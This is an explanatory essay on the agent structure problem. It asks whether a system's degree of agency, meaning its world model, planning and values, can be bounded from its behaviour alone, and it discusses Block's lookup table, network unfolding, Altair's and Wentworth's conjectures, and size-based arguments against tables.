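# Bounding a system's degree of agency from its external behaviour, and the limits of such inference

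## What it means to bound agency from behaviour

Researchers in agent foundations, a field that tries to say mathematically what agents are, use "agent" to mean a system with a particular internal organisation: it models its surroundings, works out what its possible actions would lead to, and prefers some outcomes to others. To bound a system's agency from its behaviour is to infer, without looking inside it, a lower or upper limit on how much of this organisation it has. Behaviourists in psychology earlier asked a related question when they tried to understand people and animals from their outward responses to stimuli.

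Researchers disagree about whether such an argument can work. Some hold that a system's behaviour does not determine its internal structure. Others conjecture that a compact and widely successful policy must have a minimum degree of agent-like structure, which could be computed from its size, running time and score. Still others treat agency as a way of describing behaviour, which leaves nothing further to infer about the system's internals.

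### Behaviour and structure

In the usual setting, a system interacts with an environment, which is everything outside the system. The environment is in some state and emits an observation. The system receives the observation, updates any memory it has and outputs an action. The action changes the environment's state, and the environment emits the next observation. Researchers call the system a policy, a deliberately neutral term, since a policy may turn out to be an agent, a thermostat or a list of canned responses.

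Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* models a policy as a set of memory states M, a rule that maps the current memory state and an observation to a new memory state, and a rule that maps the memory state to an action. From a fixed starting memory state, every sequence of observations o₁, …, oₜ leads to exactly one next action. This map from the history of observations to the next action is the policy's behaviour. (If the policy uses chance, the map gives a probability for each action.) The policy's structure is how it computes the map, meaning what the memory states are and what the update rule does with them. Two policies can have the same behaviour even if their memory states and update rules are quite different.

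Every computable function has infinitely many algorithms that implement it. *Behavior versus structure*, by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, gives the example of x + x, which adds a number to itself, and 2x, which multiplies it by two. Mathematicians count these as the same function because a function is just a set of input-output pairs, and both expressions produce the same pairs. Sorting is another example. Bubble sort swaps neighbouring items until none is out of order, while quicksort picks one item, divides the rest into smaller and larger ones, and does the same to each part. Both return the same sorted list, so someone who sees only the lists cannot tell which program produced them. Timing the programs might help, since quicksort is usually much faster on long lists, so whether an observer can tell them apart depends partly on what the observer counts as output.

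### Agent structure and its degree

Altair's working account of agent structure has three parts. A world model starts with no information about which environment the policy is in and changes as observations arrive. A planning process identifies candidate actions and uses the world model to predict the outcome of each. A representation of values then selects the preferred outcome, and the policy takes the corresponding action. Dovetail's *Agent* adds a boundary between the agent and its environment, and input and output channels, both of which the loop already includes. The page also allows for untidy cases, such as a world model mixed up with the planning strategy.

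Since real systems may have these parts only roughly, Altair proposes a degree of agent structure, a number that would be 0 for a bare lookup table (a list with one action for every possible history) and 1 for an ideal agent. This number has no accepted definition. Altair says it would be a function from policies to numbers between 0 and 1 but does not define the function. Dovetail suggests measuring the distance from an ideal agent but gives no way to do so.

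Other accounts of agency do not use such a scale. Abel and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, treat agency as all or nothing. A system has it if and only if it meets four conditions, though they leave room for a graded version. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, sort systems into three classes. Systems in the lowest class react to input without memory, those in the middle class have memory but fixed rules, and those in the highest class have rules that change with their own activity. They claim only that agency requires the highest class, and they do not endorse any single definition of it.

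It is hard to define what a degree of agency measures, as a discussion from 2022 shows. John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) requires an agent's world model and its search for plans to be separable subsystems, each of which exchanges only a narrow kind of information with the rest. Alex Flint replied with a design that has no such division. It keeps a provisional plan and repeatedly draws a batch of candidate world models, scores each by how well it fits the evidence, and adjusts the plan towards what would work in each one, in proportion to the scores. Flint claims that, given enough repetitions, the plan should approach the one that an agent with separate subsystems would have chosen, though with more computation. The system never stores a world model that sums up its beliefs, so it scores low by Wentworth's criterion, but it scores about as high as the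 agent with separate subsystems by a criterion that looks at what the computation achieves. Until someone settles cases like this, a statement such as "this system's degree is at least 0.6" has no definite meaning, and the provable results concern single ingredients of agency, such as how much information a policy must hold.

### What kind of bound, and from what evidence

A lower bound guarantees that the degree of agency is at least some value. Success is the natural evidence for one, because a policy that does well in sufficiently varied circumstances must have been keeping track of something. An upper bound guarantees that the degree is at most some value, and failure usually cannot establish one. Kagan and colleagues point out that the best poker player at the table can lose to bad cards, and that a brain has no less capacity for agency when its body cannot carry out the intended movement.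 A policy might also contain a planner that stays idle throughout the test. Very simple behaviour does not establish an upper bound either, since a policy that always outputs the same action may be a fixed wire or an elaborate planner whose values happen to favour that action every time.

Bounds can also be either guaranteed or only probable. A guaranteed bound holds for every policy that behaves in the stated way and meets the stated conditions, so a single counterexample refutes it. A probable bound holds for most such policies, or for the ones likely to arise, and requires some account of each policy's prior probability. Much of the literature aims for probable bounds. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* conjectures that a system with agent-like behaviour "probably has agent-like structure". Wentworth hopes for a conclusion that is "very likely" to hold, with a probability that approaches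 1 as the system grows or comes under stronger optimisation. When Flint asked whether one counterexample would refute this, Wentworth answered that it could in principle, but that he would first suspect a fault in the statement of the problem, especially if the counterexample worked only under very specific conditions.

How much an observer can infer also depends on what they have seen. The weakest evidence is a passive record of what the policy did in the environments it happened to encounter. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows how little such a record can establish, even when the observer can assume a great deal. In the paper's example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease that blood pressure also influences. The observer knows how patients fare on each treatment, that the system has learned these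 effects correctly, and that it aims for the best average outcome. Someone then proposes using the system for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at the improved level.

Two causal models of the disease fit the record exactly, and they disagree about these new patients:

| Patients on the second drug | Success with treatment 0 | Success with treatment 1 | The system chooses |
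|---|---|---|---|
| If the system holds the first model | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 | treatment 1 |
| If the system holds the second model | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 | treatment 0 |

The success rates follow from the equations that Bellot and colleagues give for the two models. In the medical case, an observer cannot tell from the passive record which model the system has internalised, and so cannot predict what the system will do, even after assuming that it has a world model. Bellot and colleagues also prove that in other cases a record does rule out some choices, more readily when the new condition was already common in the old data.

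An observer who can choose the environments can resolve that uncertainty by giving the system some patients on the second drug and seeing which treatment it picks. Each such experiment still reveals only a few entries of the map from histories to actions.

The most an observer could have is the complete map, which gives the policy's action for every possible history. Nobody obtains this for a system of any substantial size. With only two possible observations per step, there are 2^t histories of length t, or more than a billion at thirty steps. Even the complete map would not determine the system's structure, since x + x and 2x have the same map, and no amount of testing can settle what the complete map leaves open. Any argument from behaviour to structure therefore needs a further premise about which mechanisms are possible or likely, such as a limit on the policy's size.

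### Success in a narrow class of environments

Even unbroken success is little evidence of agency if the environments are all of one easy kind. Altair illustrates this with mazes that have no loops. A walker can solve any such maze by keeping one hand on the wall from the entrance onward. The walls are all connected and can be pictured as stretched out into a single ring, so following them leads to the exit. This rule needs no map, no memory of the route and no comparison of paths. An old Windows screensaver used it to cross a new random maze each time, and always succeeded because its generator produced only loop-free mazes.

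The variety of the environment class (the set of environments in which the policy runs) matters far more than the number of trials. A wall-follower will solve a million loop-free mazes, but a planner would too, so most of those trials add no useful evidence. A single maze with the goal in the middle, surrounded by looping passages, can be more informative, because the wall-follower may trace the outer walls and return to the entrance without reaching the goal.

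Wider classes of mazes require more of a policy, though perhaps less than one would expect. A walker who starts on a detached ring of wall inside a maze and follows the hand-on-wall rule will circle it forever, but can get out with the Pledge algorithm, which adds a running count of the angles turned. Trémaux's algorithm, from the nineteenth century, works in every maze with well-defined passages. The walker marks each passage on the way through and prefers unmarked ones. The minimum memory needed therefore grows from none, to a single count, to a record of where the walker has been. None of these methods involves planning, which means predicting the outcomes of candidate actions and comparing them.

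In *Agent*, Dovetail extrapolates from this kind of growth to argue that we should expect a world model. In a sufficiently varied class of environments, actions that improve matters in one make them worse in another. A policy that reliably improves matters in all of them must be using its observations to find out which one it is in. That seems right, but it shows only that the policy uses information. Showing that the system also has a planner and values would require separate arguments.

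*Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured*, by a research fellow at Dovetail, turns part of the intuition into a theorem. In any single finite environment, a long enough lookup table can score arbitrarily close to the best possible, so a score there implies nothing about structure. The theorem therefore concerns a sequence of ever larger environments, and assumes that the policy runs on a machine with a fixed, finite number of internal states. If the policy's total score grows faster than that of every policy that repeats one action forever, then there are at least two actions that it takes in response to infinitely many different inputs each. A finite machine can do this only by looping through its states, and so treating many inputs alike. This guarantees a very low minimum of structure, which the fellow calls a long way from agency. The guarantee also depends on a rate of growth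 across infinitely many environments, which no finite set of tests can establish.

### Why a bound would be useful

A bound on a system's agency is appealing because it could tell us about the system's behaviour in conditions nobody has tested. A system's internal mechanism determines its responses to all inputs, including untested ones. Dovetail argues in *Behavior versus structure* that agent-like behaviour on some inputs need not carry over to others, whereas agent structure does imply agent-like behaviour in general. Dovetail has AI systems in mind, and considers agents much more dangerous than other types of system. Developers already train AI systems to a measured level of performance, so a theorem that inferred structure from performance would let them use that measurement to derive a lower bound on a system's agency. Dovetail notes in *Defining agents* that a way to detect agents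 might also show where a system's world model and values are located, but finding a formal criterion is still one of the group's research problems.

Altair calls a disproof of the conjecture "equally exciting". It would mean that a system with no agent structure at all can perform well and reliably across a wide range of environments. Dovetail adds that engineers might then learn to build such systems on purpose, which would ease the economic pressure to build agents. A convincing disproof may be harder to get than a proof. Wentworth would accept a proof in any mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, while a disproof would have to cover every such framework.

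Dovetail's further inference that systems without agent structure would be less dangerous needs some care, because things with no world model or planning of their own can still do enormous harm. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, Flint listed several such things that change distant parts of the world, including a nuclear bomb, a pathogen loose in a large population, and a computer set to wait a day and then take over other machines through a flaw in their software. Adam Jermyn replied that the last one works only until someone patches the flaw, whereas a system with a world model and the ability to plan could go on to look for other flaws.

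## The view that behaviour leaves internal structure open

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that something could hold an intelligent conversation without thinking. This is hard to accept because such a conversation seems to require thought. It is easier to accept that x + x and 2x behave alike but differ inside, because little depends on the difference.

Block started with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person for a fixed time, such as an hour. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Some philosophers and computer scientists had defined intelligence, roughly, as passing this test, and Block revised their definition before arguing against it. He removed the judge because people are gullible and had confided in a 200-line program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking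 out keywords. He also required only the capacity to reply sensibly, so that an intelligent person who is paralysed or playing dumb still counts. Under the revised definition, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

### Block's machine

Two people typing for an hour can produce only finitely many different conversations. Block imagines a team that lists every conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible, perhaps by writing the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. A simple machine stores the list. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the person replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. In a smaller version, the team writes only one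 reply to each possible opening remark, one to each possible response to that reply, and so on, which turns the list into a branching tree.

Block's machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, yet he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He attributes all the intelligence it shows to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and so plays brilliantly without needing any skill. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

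Block calls the machine unintelligent because its processing is of the most elementary sort, not because its answers came from programmers. He says in a footnote that he would judge it the same way if it had come together by cosmic accident, with no programmers. He also denies that intelligent beings must work as we do. If Martians wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their psychological mechanisms were very different from ours. His argument requires only that one kind of processing can produce intelligent behaviour without intelligence.

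Block's verdict relies on an intuition about what deserves to be called intelligent, which his critics dispute. An argument about agent structure does not need that intuition. The machine has a list and a search routine. It does not predict the outcomes of possible replies or compare them, so even someone who considers it intelligent can agree that it contains no planner.

### Copying a planner into a table

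Block extends the argument from conversation to all behaviour. An intelligent being could have sense organs that distinguish only finitely many inputs. He imagines Martians, for example, whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain grids of black and white dots. A grid of a given size can show only finitely many pictures, and only finitely many sequences of them fit in a limited time. Programmers could therefore, in principle, list a response to every sequence, and a robot that followed the list would have every behavioural capacity of a person.

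The same recipe works for any system that receives one of k possible observations at each of T steps. There are k + k² + … + k^T possible histories, and a copyist needs only to run the system on each one and write down what it does next. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that the entries need not include the system's own earlier outputs, since these follow from the inputs. (For a system that uses chance they do not follow, so the entries must include them.)

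A small case can be written out in full. Suppose that a planner watches someone flip a biased coin. It knows that the coin favours one side and lands that way three times in four, and it starts out thinking that either side is equally likely to be the favoured one. After each flip it bets on the next, and it prefers to win. It updates its estimate of the bias, works out the chance that each bet would win, and places the better bet, choosing heads if they are equal. After one head, the chance that the coin favours heads is 3/4. The chance that the next flip is heads is then 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8, so the planner bets on heads. This is a very small agent, with a world model, two candidate actions and a preference between outcomes. Its bets over three steps are:

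| Flips seen | The planner's bet after each history | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| One | H → H, T → T | 2 |
| Two | HH → H, HT → H, TH → H, TT → T | 4 |
| Three | HHH → H, HHT → H, HTH → H, HTT → T, THH → H, THT → T, TTH → T, TTT → T | 8 |

A machine that stores these 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 entries places the same bets as the planner without estimating or comparing anything. An observer who controls the coin can show both systems any sequence of up to three flips, restart them as often as they like, and choose each flip based on the earlier bets. But the two systems bet the same way after all 14 possible histories, so no test limited to three flips per run can tell them apart.

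A third system could keep a tally of heads and tails and bet on whichever is ahead, choosing heads when they are tied. It would place the same fourteen bets as the planner and the list, even though the three systems have different internal structures.

Timing might tell quicksort from bubble sort, but it would not expose a lookup table that also stores response times. McDermott uses the example of Aunt Bertha, who would take longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. He proposes storing a time with every character of every reply, so that the machine reproduces her pauses as well as her words.

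### Removing feedback from a network

Neural networks provide a second construction. A recurrent network has feedback, so its state at each step depends on its previous state: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), where x_t is the new input and h_t the new state. In a feedforward network, signals never return to an earlier unit.

An engineer can replace a recurrent network that runs for T steps with a feedforward one by making T copies of the part that computes f and connecting them in a row. The first copy takes the starting state h₀ and the input x₁ and computes h₁. The second takes h₁ and x₂ and computes h₂, and so on to h_T. Each copy produces the output the original network would have produced at that step, and no signal goes back. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), a paper on visual recognition, states the result for any recurrent network that runs for a finite time. *From the Phenomenology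 to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* works through an example in which the two kinds of network match over at least four time steps. The feedforward version stores past inputs by passing each value along a chain of nodes, one node per step.

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, call this replacement unfolding. They use it in a dispute about consciousness, but the formal point does not depend on that dispute. They justify the replacement with theorems showing that recurrent and feedforward networks can both approximate any input-output function arbitrarily closely, so infinitely many networks of each kind can approximate a given function. Copying the network step by step is less general but gives an exact match.

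Doerig and colleagues also show how to add feedback without changing the outputs. They insert a recurrent device partway through a feedforward network and follow it with a second network that undoes the device's effect on the signal. An observer who sees only inputs and outputs therefore cannot establish whether a system has feedback.

However, unfolding changes less than the table does. Each state h₁, h₂, …, h_T still occurs in the unfolded network, spread over the copies, so if the recurrent network tracked its position in a maze, the unfolded one does too. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes the two networks as equivalent in their algorithm and different in their causal structure. Unfolding therefore shows that the same behaviour can come from different causal structures. The table is needed to show that it can also come from different algorithms, because the table keeps only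 the answers and none of the intermediate steps.

Scientists who compare models of the brain face the same limit. In *Recurrent Network Dynamics; a Link between Form and Motion*, a recurrent model of the visual system fitted the experimental data and generalised to new samples, while a feedforward model did not. The researchers still declined to conclude that the visual system needs recurrent connections, because an equally good feedforward network must exist. They argue that performance alone cannot decide between architectures, and that modellers must use other grounds, such as how easily they can find a solution in each.

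*Integrated world modeling theory expanded* objects that the two kinds of network are equivalent only when they start from the same conditions and run under identical circumstances, and that they tend to diverge when someone intervenes on them. But an experimenter who damages or rewires a network has more than black-box access, which means being able to give a system inputs and see its outputs without looking inside. Doerig and colleagues explicitly exclude measurements of a system's internal workings from their claim.

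### Why the guaranteed lower bound is zero

Let B be any behaviour over a fixed number of steps, with finitely many possible observations at each, and let s(π) be the degree of agent structure of a policy π. A guaranteed lower bound must hold for every policy that has behaviour B, so it cannot exceed the smallest value of s(π) among them. One of those policies is a bare lookup table copied from B, which has degree 0. The degree cannot be negative, so the best guaranteed lower bound is 0.

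Behaviour alone gives a lower bound of zero on a system's degree of agency, even if that behaviour is a perfect score over a million games. The same holds for any future definition of the degree that assigns zero to a bare lookup table.

The result does not imply that a successful system is likely to be a lookup table. An observer who knows how people build systems or how animals evolve may have excellent reasons to think that the system is not one, and these reasons may support a probable bound on its degree of agency.

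McDermott objects to dismissing the table as unintelligent merely because it is a table. He imagines that cognitive scientists one day write a program that correctly models a person's mind. If the program runs for only an hour, it can pass through only finitely many states, so an automatic procedure could expand it into a table, much as programmers speed up software by storing answers in advance. He argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should credit the expanded version with them too.

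This is a serious reply to Block's comparison with a toaster, but it is weaker as a defence of a bound on structure. Expanding the program preserves its behaviour but removes the step in which it compares predicted outcomes. In the coin planner, this can happen in stages. A programmer could first store the chance of heads after each history, which leaves a system that still compares its two bets, and then store the bets themselves, which removes the comparison. A reasonable measure of agent structure would fall during this process, though nobody has established by how much.

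McDermott also rejects tables written by people as test cases. He begins with an actor who plays Aunt Bertha and answers the judge live. He then imagines a crowd of actors who record answers to every possible next remark, then to every possible pair of remarks, and so on until they have recorded the whole hour in advance. He finds no point in this series where the judge stops talking to the actors. Block had already distinguished his machine from a two-way radio, because the judge's questions never reach the people who wrote the answers. They disagree about who deserves credit for the replies, but on either view the machine itself contains only a list, and the bound on agency applies to the machine.

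### Finite tests, unlimited size and mere possibility

The table argument depends on a finite horizon, a limit on the number of steps. The coin table, for example, has no entry for a fourth flip. A long enough table can pass a test of any given length, but no finite table of this kind can pass tests of every length. Block considers the suggestion that examiners choose the length at random so that programmers cannot prepare for it. He replies that people have limits too, since few could pass a ninety-year test and nobody could pass a five-hundred-year one. A critic might answer that human thinking could go on indefinitely if we had unlimited memory and never died. Block agrees, because the critic is now describing the mechanism inside people, not just their behaviour.

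The argument also places no limit on the table's size, which McDermott puts at roughly 10^17,500 nodes for an hour's conversation. Block is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so he needs the machine only to be logically possible, even if nobody could ever build it. He adds that physics may not forbid it, since matter might be infinitely divisible and so able to store unlimited information in a small space.

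Some of Block's critics think mere possibility is irrelevant. McDermott quotes the philosophers Copeland and Proudfoot, who argue that Turing never defined thinking. On their reading, he claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in his test thinks, so a machine that could exist only in some other possible world is no counterexample. McDermott himself does not see what difference the possible worlds make. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, uses physics to calculate that a memorising machine could not get through a test of even half a minute. Shieber accepts that passing the test does not logically entail intelligence, but argues that the test can still reveal the further conditions that intelligence requires.

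These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different sets of policies. Block's machine is a valid counterexample if a bound must cover every conceivable policy, and the bound is then zero. A long enough test excludes the full table if the bound only has to cover policies that could physically exist. Block would point out that a limit on size is already a condition on what is inside the system. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed adding such a condition to the definition of intelligence, requiring the system to avoid an exponential explosion of search. Block answered that this conceded his main claim.

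Ruling out the full table does not by itself raise the bound on planning, either. The tally in the coin example is tiny, and it matches the planner's bets after any number of flips. It holds some information about the coin, because it tracks which side is ahead, but it never predicts or compares outcomes. Inferring a planner from success and small size therefore also requires showing that the task has no such shortcut.

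## The view that compact, successful systems must be built like agents

A lookup table can match any planner for a fixed number of steps, but as the number of steps grows, the table soon becomes far too large to build. Real systems are much smaller, which suggests a way to raise the lower bound on agency above zero. If a system succeeds in many environments and is too small to store a list of answers, it must compute them, and perhaps the only compact way to do that is to model the environment and plan. Scott Garrabrant, Wentworth and Altair have each tried to state this idea as a mathematical claim, but none of their versions is yet precise enough to prove.

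### Garrabrant's question

In 2019 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He said he did not know what either term should mean. He wanted to find definitions that would make the implication true and useful while keeping to the spirit of the question, but he mostly expected that nobody could. He tentatively described an agent-like architecture as a system with a world model and a goal, which searches its possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal.

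Garrabrant did not accept a giant lookup table as a direct counterexample. Such a table has no agent structure inside it, but something had to pick it out from an astronomical number of possible tables, nearly all of them useless, and perhaps only an agent could do that. The fourteen-entry coin table fits this suggestion, since a copyist filled it in by running a planner. Garrabrant gave a similar answer about a program that prints every possible table. The good table is in the output, but it may take an agent to pick it out.

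His longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the agent structure to be in the program, in the program's causal history, or in the process that brought the program to the observer's attention. He compared this to the claim that correlation does imply causation. When two things are correlated, neither has to cause the other, but the correlation usually has some causal explanation, such as a common cause or a biased choice of cases.

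This version is easier to defend but less useful for bounding the system itself. The coin table and its history together contain a complete agent, even though the table alone has zero agent structure.

Deciding where a history should stop is also hard. One commenter on Wentworth's post dismissed the example of a computer that automatically attacks other machines, arguing that hardly any initial states of a computer contain such an attack, so it was probably written by a programmer, who has a world model. Someone replied that hardly any initial states of a lump of carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen contain such a programmer either, and that a programmer is much more complicated than the attack.

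A commenter on Garrabrant's question traced the history further back, to evolution, using the example of the *Sphex* wasp, which responds to the same stimulus in the same way every time. The commenter suggested that the wasp might be part of a larger agent whose search took place among the wasp's ancestors. Garrabrant wanted his definition to be broad enough to include evolution, but he suspected that evolution alone could not get much beyond wasp-like behaviour without producing something that does its own searching.

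Broad definitions can make the claim trivial. If a world model is anything that carries information about the environment, and search any process that yields information about outcomes, then almost anything that reliably produces a specific result has both. Garrabrant pointed out that one could also make the claim true by defining agent-like behaviour as behaviour that only an agent-like architecture can produce. An observer would learn nothing new about a system from either approach.

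### The obstacle from Rice's theorem

Garrabrant also asked whether some class of agent-like architectures can be specified equally well by what the programs do and by how they are written. He noticed an apparent conflict with Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of the function a program computes, such as returning 0 for every input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

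To see why, suppose a checker could read any program and decide whether it behaves like an agent. Take any program P and write a new one that first runs P to the end and then behaves like an agent. The new program behaves like an agent if P stops and never does anything if P runs forever, so the checker's output would show whether P stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist. If agent-like behaviour went exactly with an architecture that one could always recognise in the code, looking for that architecture in the code would amount to such a checker.

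Garrabrant thought a probabilistic claim covering the whole causal history might still be true. Wentworth does not think a disproof based on Rice's theorem would matter much, because real agents and environments are not arbitrary programs.

A lower bound also does not need an exact match between behaviour and architecture. It requires every program that behaves like an agent to have some of the architecture, but programs with the architecture may behave in other ways. Rice's theorem does not exclude such a one-way claim. The theorem also does not apply to policies that always respond in time and run for a fixed number of steps, since an examiner could in principle try every history. Altair nevertheless says that research on the problem might produce a proof that agent structure is formally undecidable.

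### Wentworth's version

Wentworth looks for the structure in the system itself. He hopes to show that if a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of their possible states, it very likely has an internal world model and a search process. Thomas Kwa, who wrote down an early statement of the problem, offered $5,000 for a precise theorem and proof, or for a disproof together with a proof of a weaker statement. The prize was set to fall to zero over about a year.

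Kwa's statement left out the word "robustly", and a commenter explained why the word matters. To control a distant point, a system has to control the chain of causes leading there and offset everything else that affects it, and offsetting influences in advance requires predicting them. An ordinary thermostat can keep a room warm without predicting anything, but it would need much more to do so while a hostile civilisation tried to cool the room. The commenter accepted that a system sheltered from most of the world could manage with simple rules. The strength of the argument for a world model therefore depends on how varied and unfamiliar the disturbances are.

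Wentworth uses "search process" to mean a subsystem that accepts a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that scores well on it. The subsystem need not list and evaluate every possible action. The world model takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. Wentworth requires each subsystem to have a Markov blanket, a boundary that carries all the statistical information passing between inside and outside. For the search process, this boundary consists of the incoming goal and the outgoing plan. Random interference, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in a world model, does not break the boundary because it brings in no useful information.

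Wentworth does not accept a proof that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts. The mathematical framework must also be able to represent our everyday world, so it must allow for facts the system cannot observe and an exponentially growing number of possible states.

### Altair's filter

In early 2024 Altair led a team of six who worked on the problem for a few hours a week. They did not have time to find and prove a theorem, but Altair wrote down the form that one might take. It works as a filter on policies:

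1. Choose a class of environments and a class of policies. The policies should include lookup tables, ideal agents and everything in between.
2. Run every policy in every environment for t steps and record the states that each environment passes through.
3. Give each policy π a single score, perf(π, t), for how good those states are across all the environments. A natural choice is the average value of the states, weighted by how likely each environment is.
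4. Discard every policy that scores below some threshold r.
5. Discard every policy whose description length is more than n bits.

The last step removes large tables. Altair wants to know how much agent structure the remaining policies must have. If s(π) is a policy's degree of agent structure, the aim is to find a function ε such that

s(π) ≥ 1 − ε

for every policy that remains, where ε depends on the running time, the score and the length limit. If ε came to 0.4 for some combination of these, every remaining policy would have a degree of at least 0.6. Someone who knew only the size of a machine-learning model, how long it had run and how well it had done could then work out its minimum degree of agent structure. Setting ε = 1 always satisfies the inequality, but the bound is then zero.

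Altair expects the minimum to rise as the running time and required score increase and the length limit decreases. But the length limit must leave room for the shortest policy that is an agent. A lower limit would filter out every agent, and perhaps every successful policy, because very short programs are limited in what they can do. If no policies remained, the claim that all remaining policies are ideal agents would be vacuously true.

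Raising the required score r can leave the set empty in the same way. With two actions available at each step, there are only 2^t sequences of t actions, so only finitely many scores are possible in a given environment. Once r exceeds the highest score, no policy passes. Altair therefore replaces the score with the shortfall from ideal performance. An examiner can make the permitted shortfall d as small as they like without excluding a policy that performs ideally.

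The hope is that ε approaches zero as t grows and d shrinks, but this may depend on the order in which t and d change. Suppose there are two possible observations and two actions at each step, and that n is one billion bits. A full table for 28 steps has 2^29 − 2 one-bit entries, or about 537 million, which leaves plenty of space under the limit for a lookup routine. If the run stays at 28 steps, a table copied from an ideal agent will pass even if the examiner demands a perfect score, so the guaranteed minimum remains zero. At 29 steps, the full table has about 1.07 billion entries and no longer fits.

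Lengthening the run therefore rules out full tables, but demanding a better score does not. If the run grows while d stays fixed, however, a crude rule that always falls slightly short may still pass, no matter how long the run is. So Altair allows that the result might hold when t and d change together, or only when one changes and the other stays fixed.

Altair has specified the kinds of input and output each function has, but has not defined the score, the environment class or the degree of agent structure. As he says, the claim is not yet a conjecture, because a conjecture must be either true or false. Someone could make the claim true by giving every short program a degree of 1, or false by giving every program a degree of 0.

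Even with a completed theorem, a policy could score well by the examiner's standard while pursuing a different but similar enough goal. Altair also accepts that the score would not reveal a second agent that stayed idle during the test.

### How large a table would have to be

If a policy receives one of two observations at each of 100 steps, a full table of its actions needs 2 + 4 + … + 2^100 = 2^101 − 2 rows, or about 2.5 × 10^30. With two possible actions and the rows in a fixed order, each row takes only one bit, but the table would still fill about 300 quadrillion one-terabyte drives. Each further step doubles the table's size. A planner's program can stay the same length however many steps it runs for, though it may need more memory and time.

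Hardly any of these tables have an equivalent short program. There are 2^(2.5 × 10^30) ways to fill in the rows, but fewer than 2^(10^9) programs are shorter than one billion bits. A behaviour can pass the length limit only if it is regular enough for a short program to reproduce it. Altair suggests that a short policy's structure is the way it compresses the table. In effect, the conjecture is that successful behaviours compress mainly into agents.

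The calculation assumes that all of these histories could occur. Suppose instead that a policy faces only 1,000 environments, that the policy and the environments are deterministic, and that they start in the same states each time. Each environment then produces a single run of 100 steps, so a table with at most 100,000 rows is enough. The size argument therefore requires a very large environment class as well as a long run. Altair considers enlarging the class as another way to exclude tables, since any finite table may eventually lack a row for a history that occurs.

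An examiner who knows a program's length can also work out how many correct answers would rule out a table. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025), a post from Altair's agent foundations fellowship, does this for tables that store a code for every input and every output. Let m be the total number of entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, and let c_i be the number of times that the i-th distinct entry appears. The most efficient code gives the shortest codewords to the commonest entries, and the smallest possible table has length

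L = Σ c_i log₂(m / c_i).

The post considers a one-million-bit program that appears to append a thousand zeros to any string it receives. If all the inputs and outputs are different, each c_i is 1 and the formula becomes m log₂ m. This reaches one million when m is about 63,000, so about 31,500 correct answers are enough to show that the program is not a table. Repeated outputs take less space to store, so an examiner can rule out a table with fewer tests by choosing inputs whose outputs vary. This is not possible for a policy with only two actions. The formula also overstates the minimum size of a table whose rows are in a fixed order, because such a table need not store its inputs.

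The post describes its result as a very weak selection theorem, meaning a proof that selecting systems for their behaviour also selects for some structure. The program might be computing a different function that happens to agree on every input so far. It might also be partly a table. The post gives the example of a program that squares the last digit of a number by finding that digit and looking up its square in a list of ten. Because the program uses the fact that only the last digit matters, it can handle any number of inputs.

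### Random questions and the size of the universe

An observer with only black-box access does not know how long the program is. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, avoids this problem by taking the storage capacity of the universe as the upper limit on the program's length. He aims to show that a short conversation can rule out Block's machine with a tiny chance of error.

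Shieber borrows from computer science the idea of an interactive proof, in which a verifier tests a claim by asking random questions. Suppose someone claims to know that two large networks of dots and lines are not the same network with its dots rearranged. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks at random, rearranges its dots and asks which one it was. If the two networks are in fact the same, the claimant can only guess, and has a 1 in 2^k chance of being right k times in a row.

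In the conversational version, an examiner draws k sequences of remarks at random from all possible sequences. Shieber supposes that a system has a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences. A system without this capacity has a less than e^(−k/16) chance of replying sensibly to more than three quarters of the sample. This bound is about 1 in 500 when k is 100 and about 1 in 10^27 when k is 1,000.

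Shieber then sets out to show that no table could have such a capacity. He assumes that the smallest region able to store one bit is about 10^−35 metres across, which allows 10^105 bits in a cubic metre. He estimates that the part of the universe that could affect any one place has a volume of less than 10^79 cubic metres. Multiplying these figures gives 10^184 bits, which he increases to 10^200 to be safe.

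A table that covers half of all possible conversations doubles in size with each extra bit of conversation, so it exceeds this limit at about 670 bits. English carries about one bit per character, because earlier letters make later ones fairly predictable. The critical length is therefore about 670 characters, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. If the universe could hold 10^1,200 bits, the length would rise only to about 4,000 characters.

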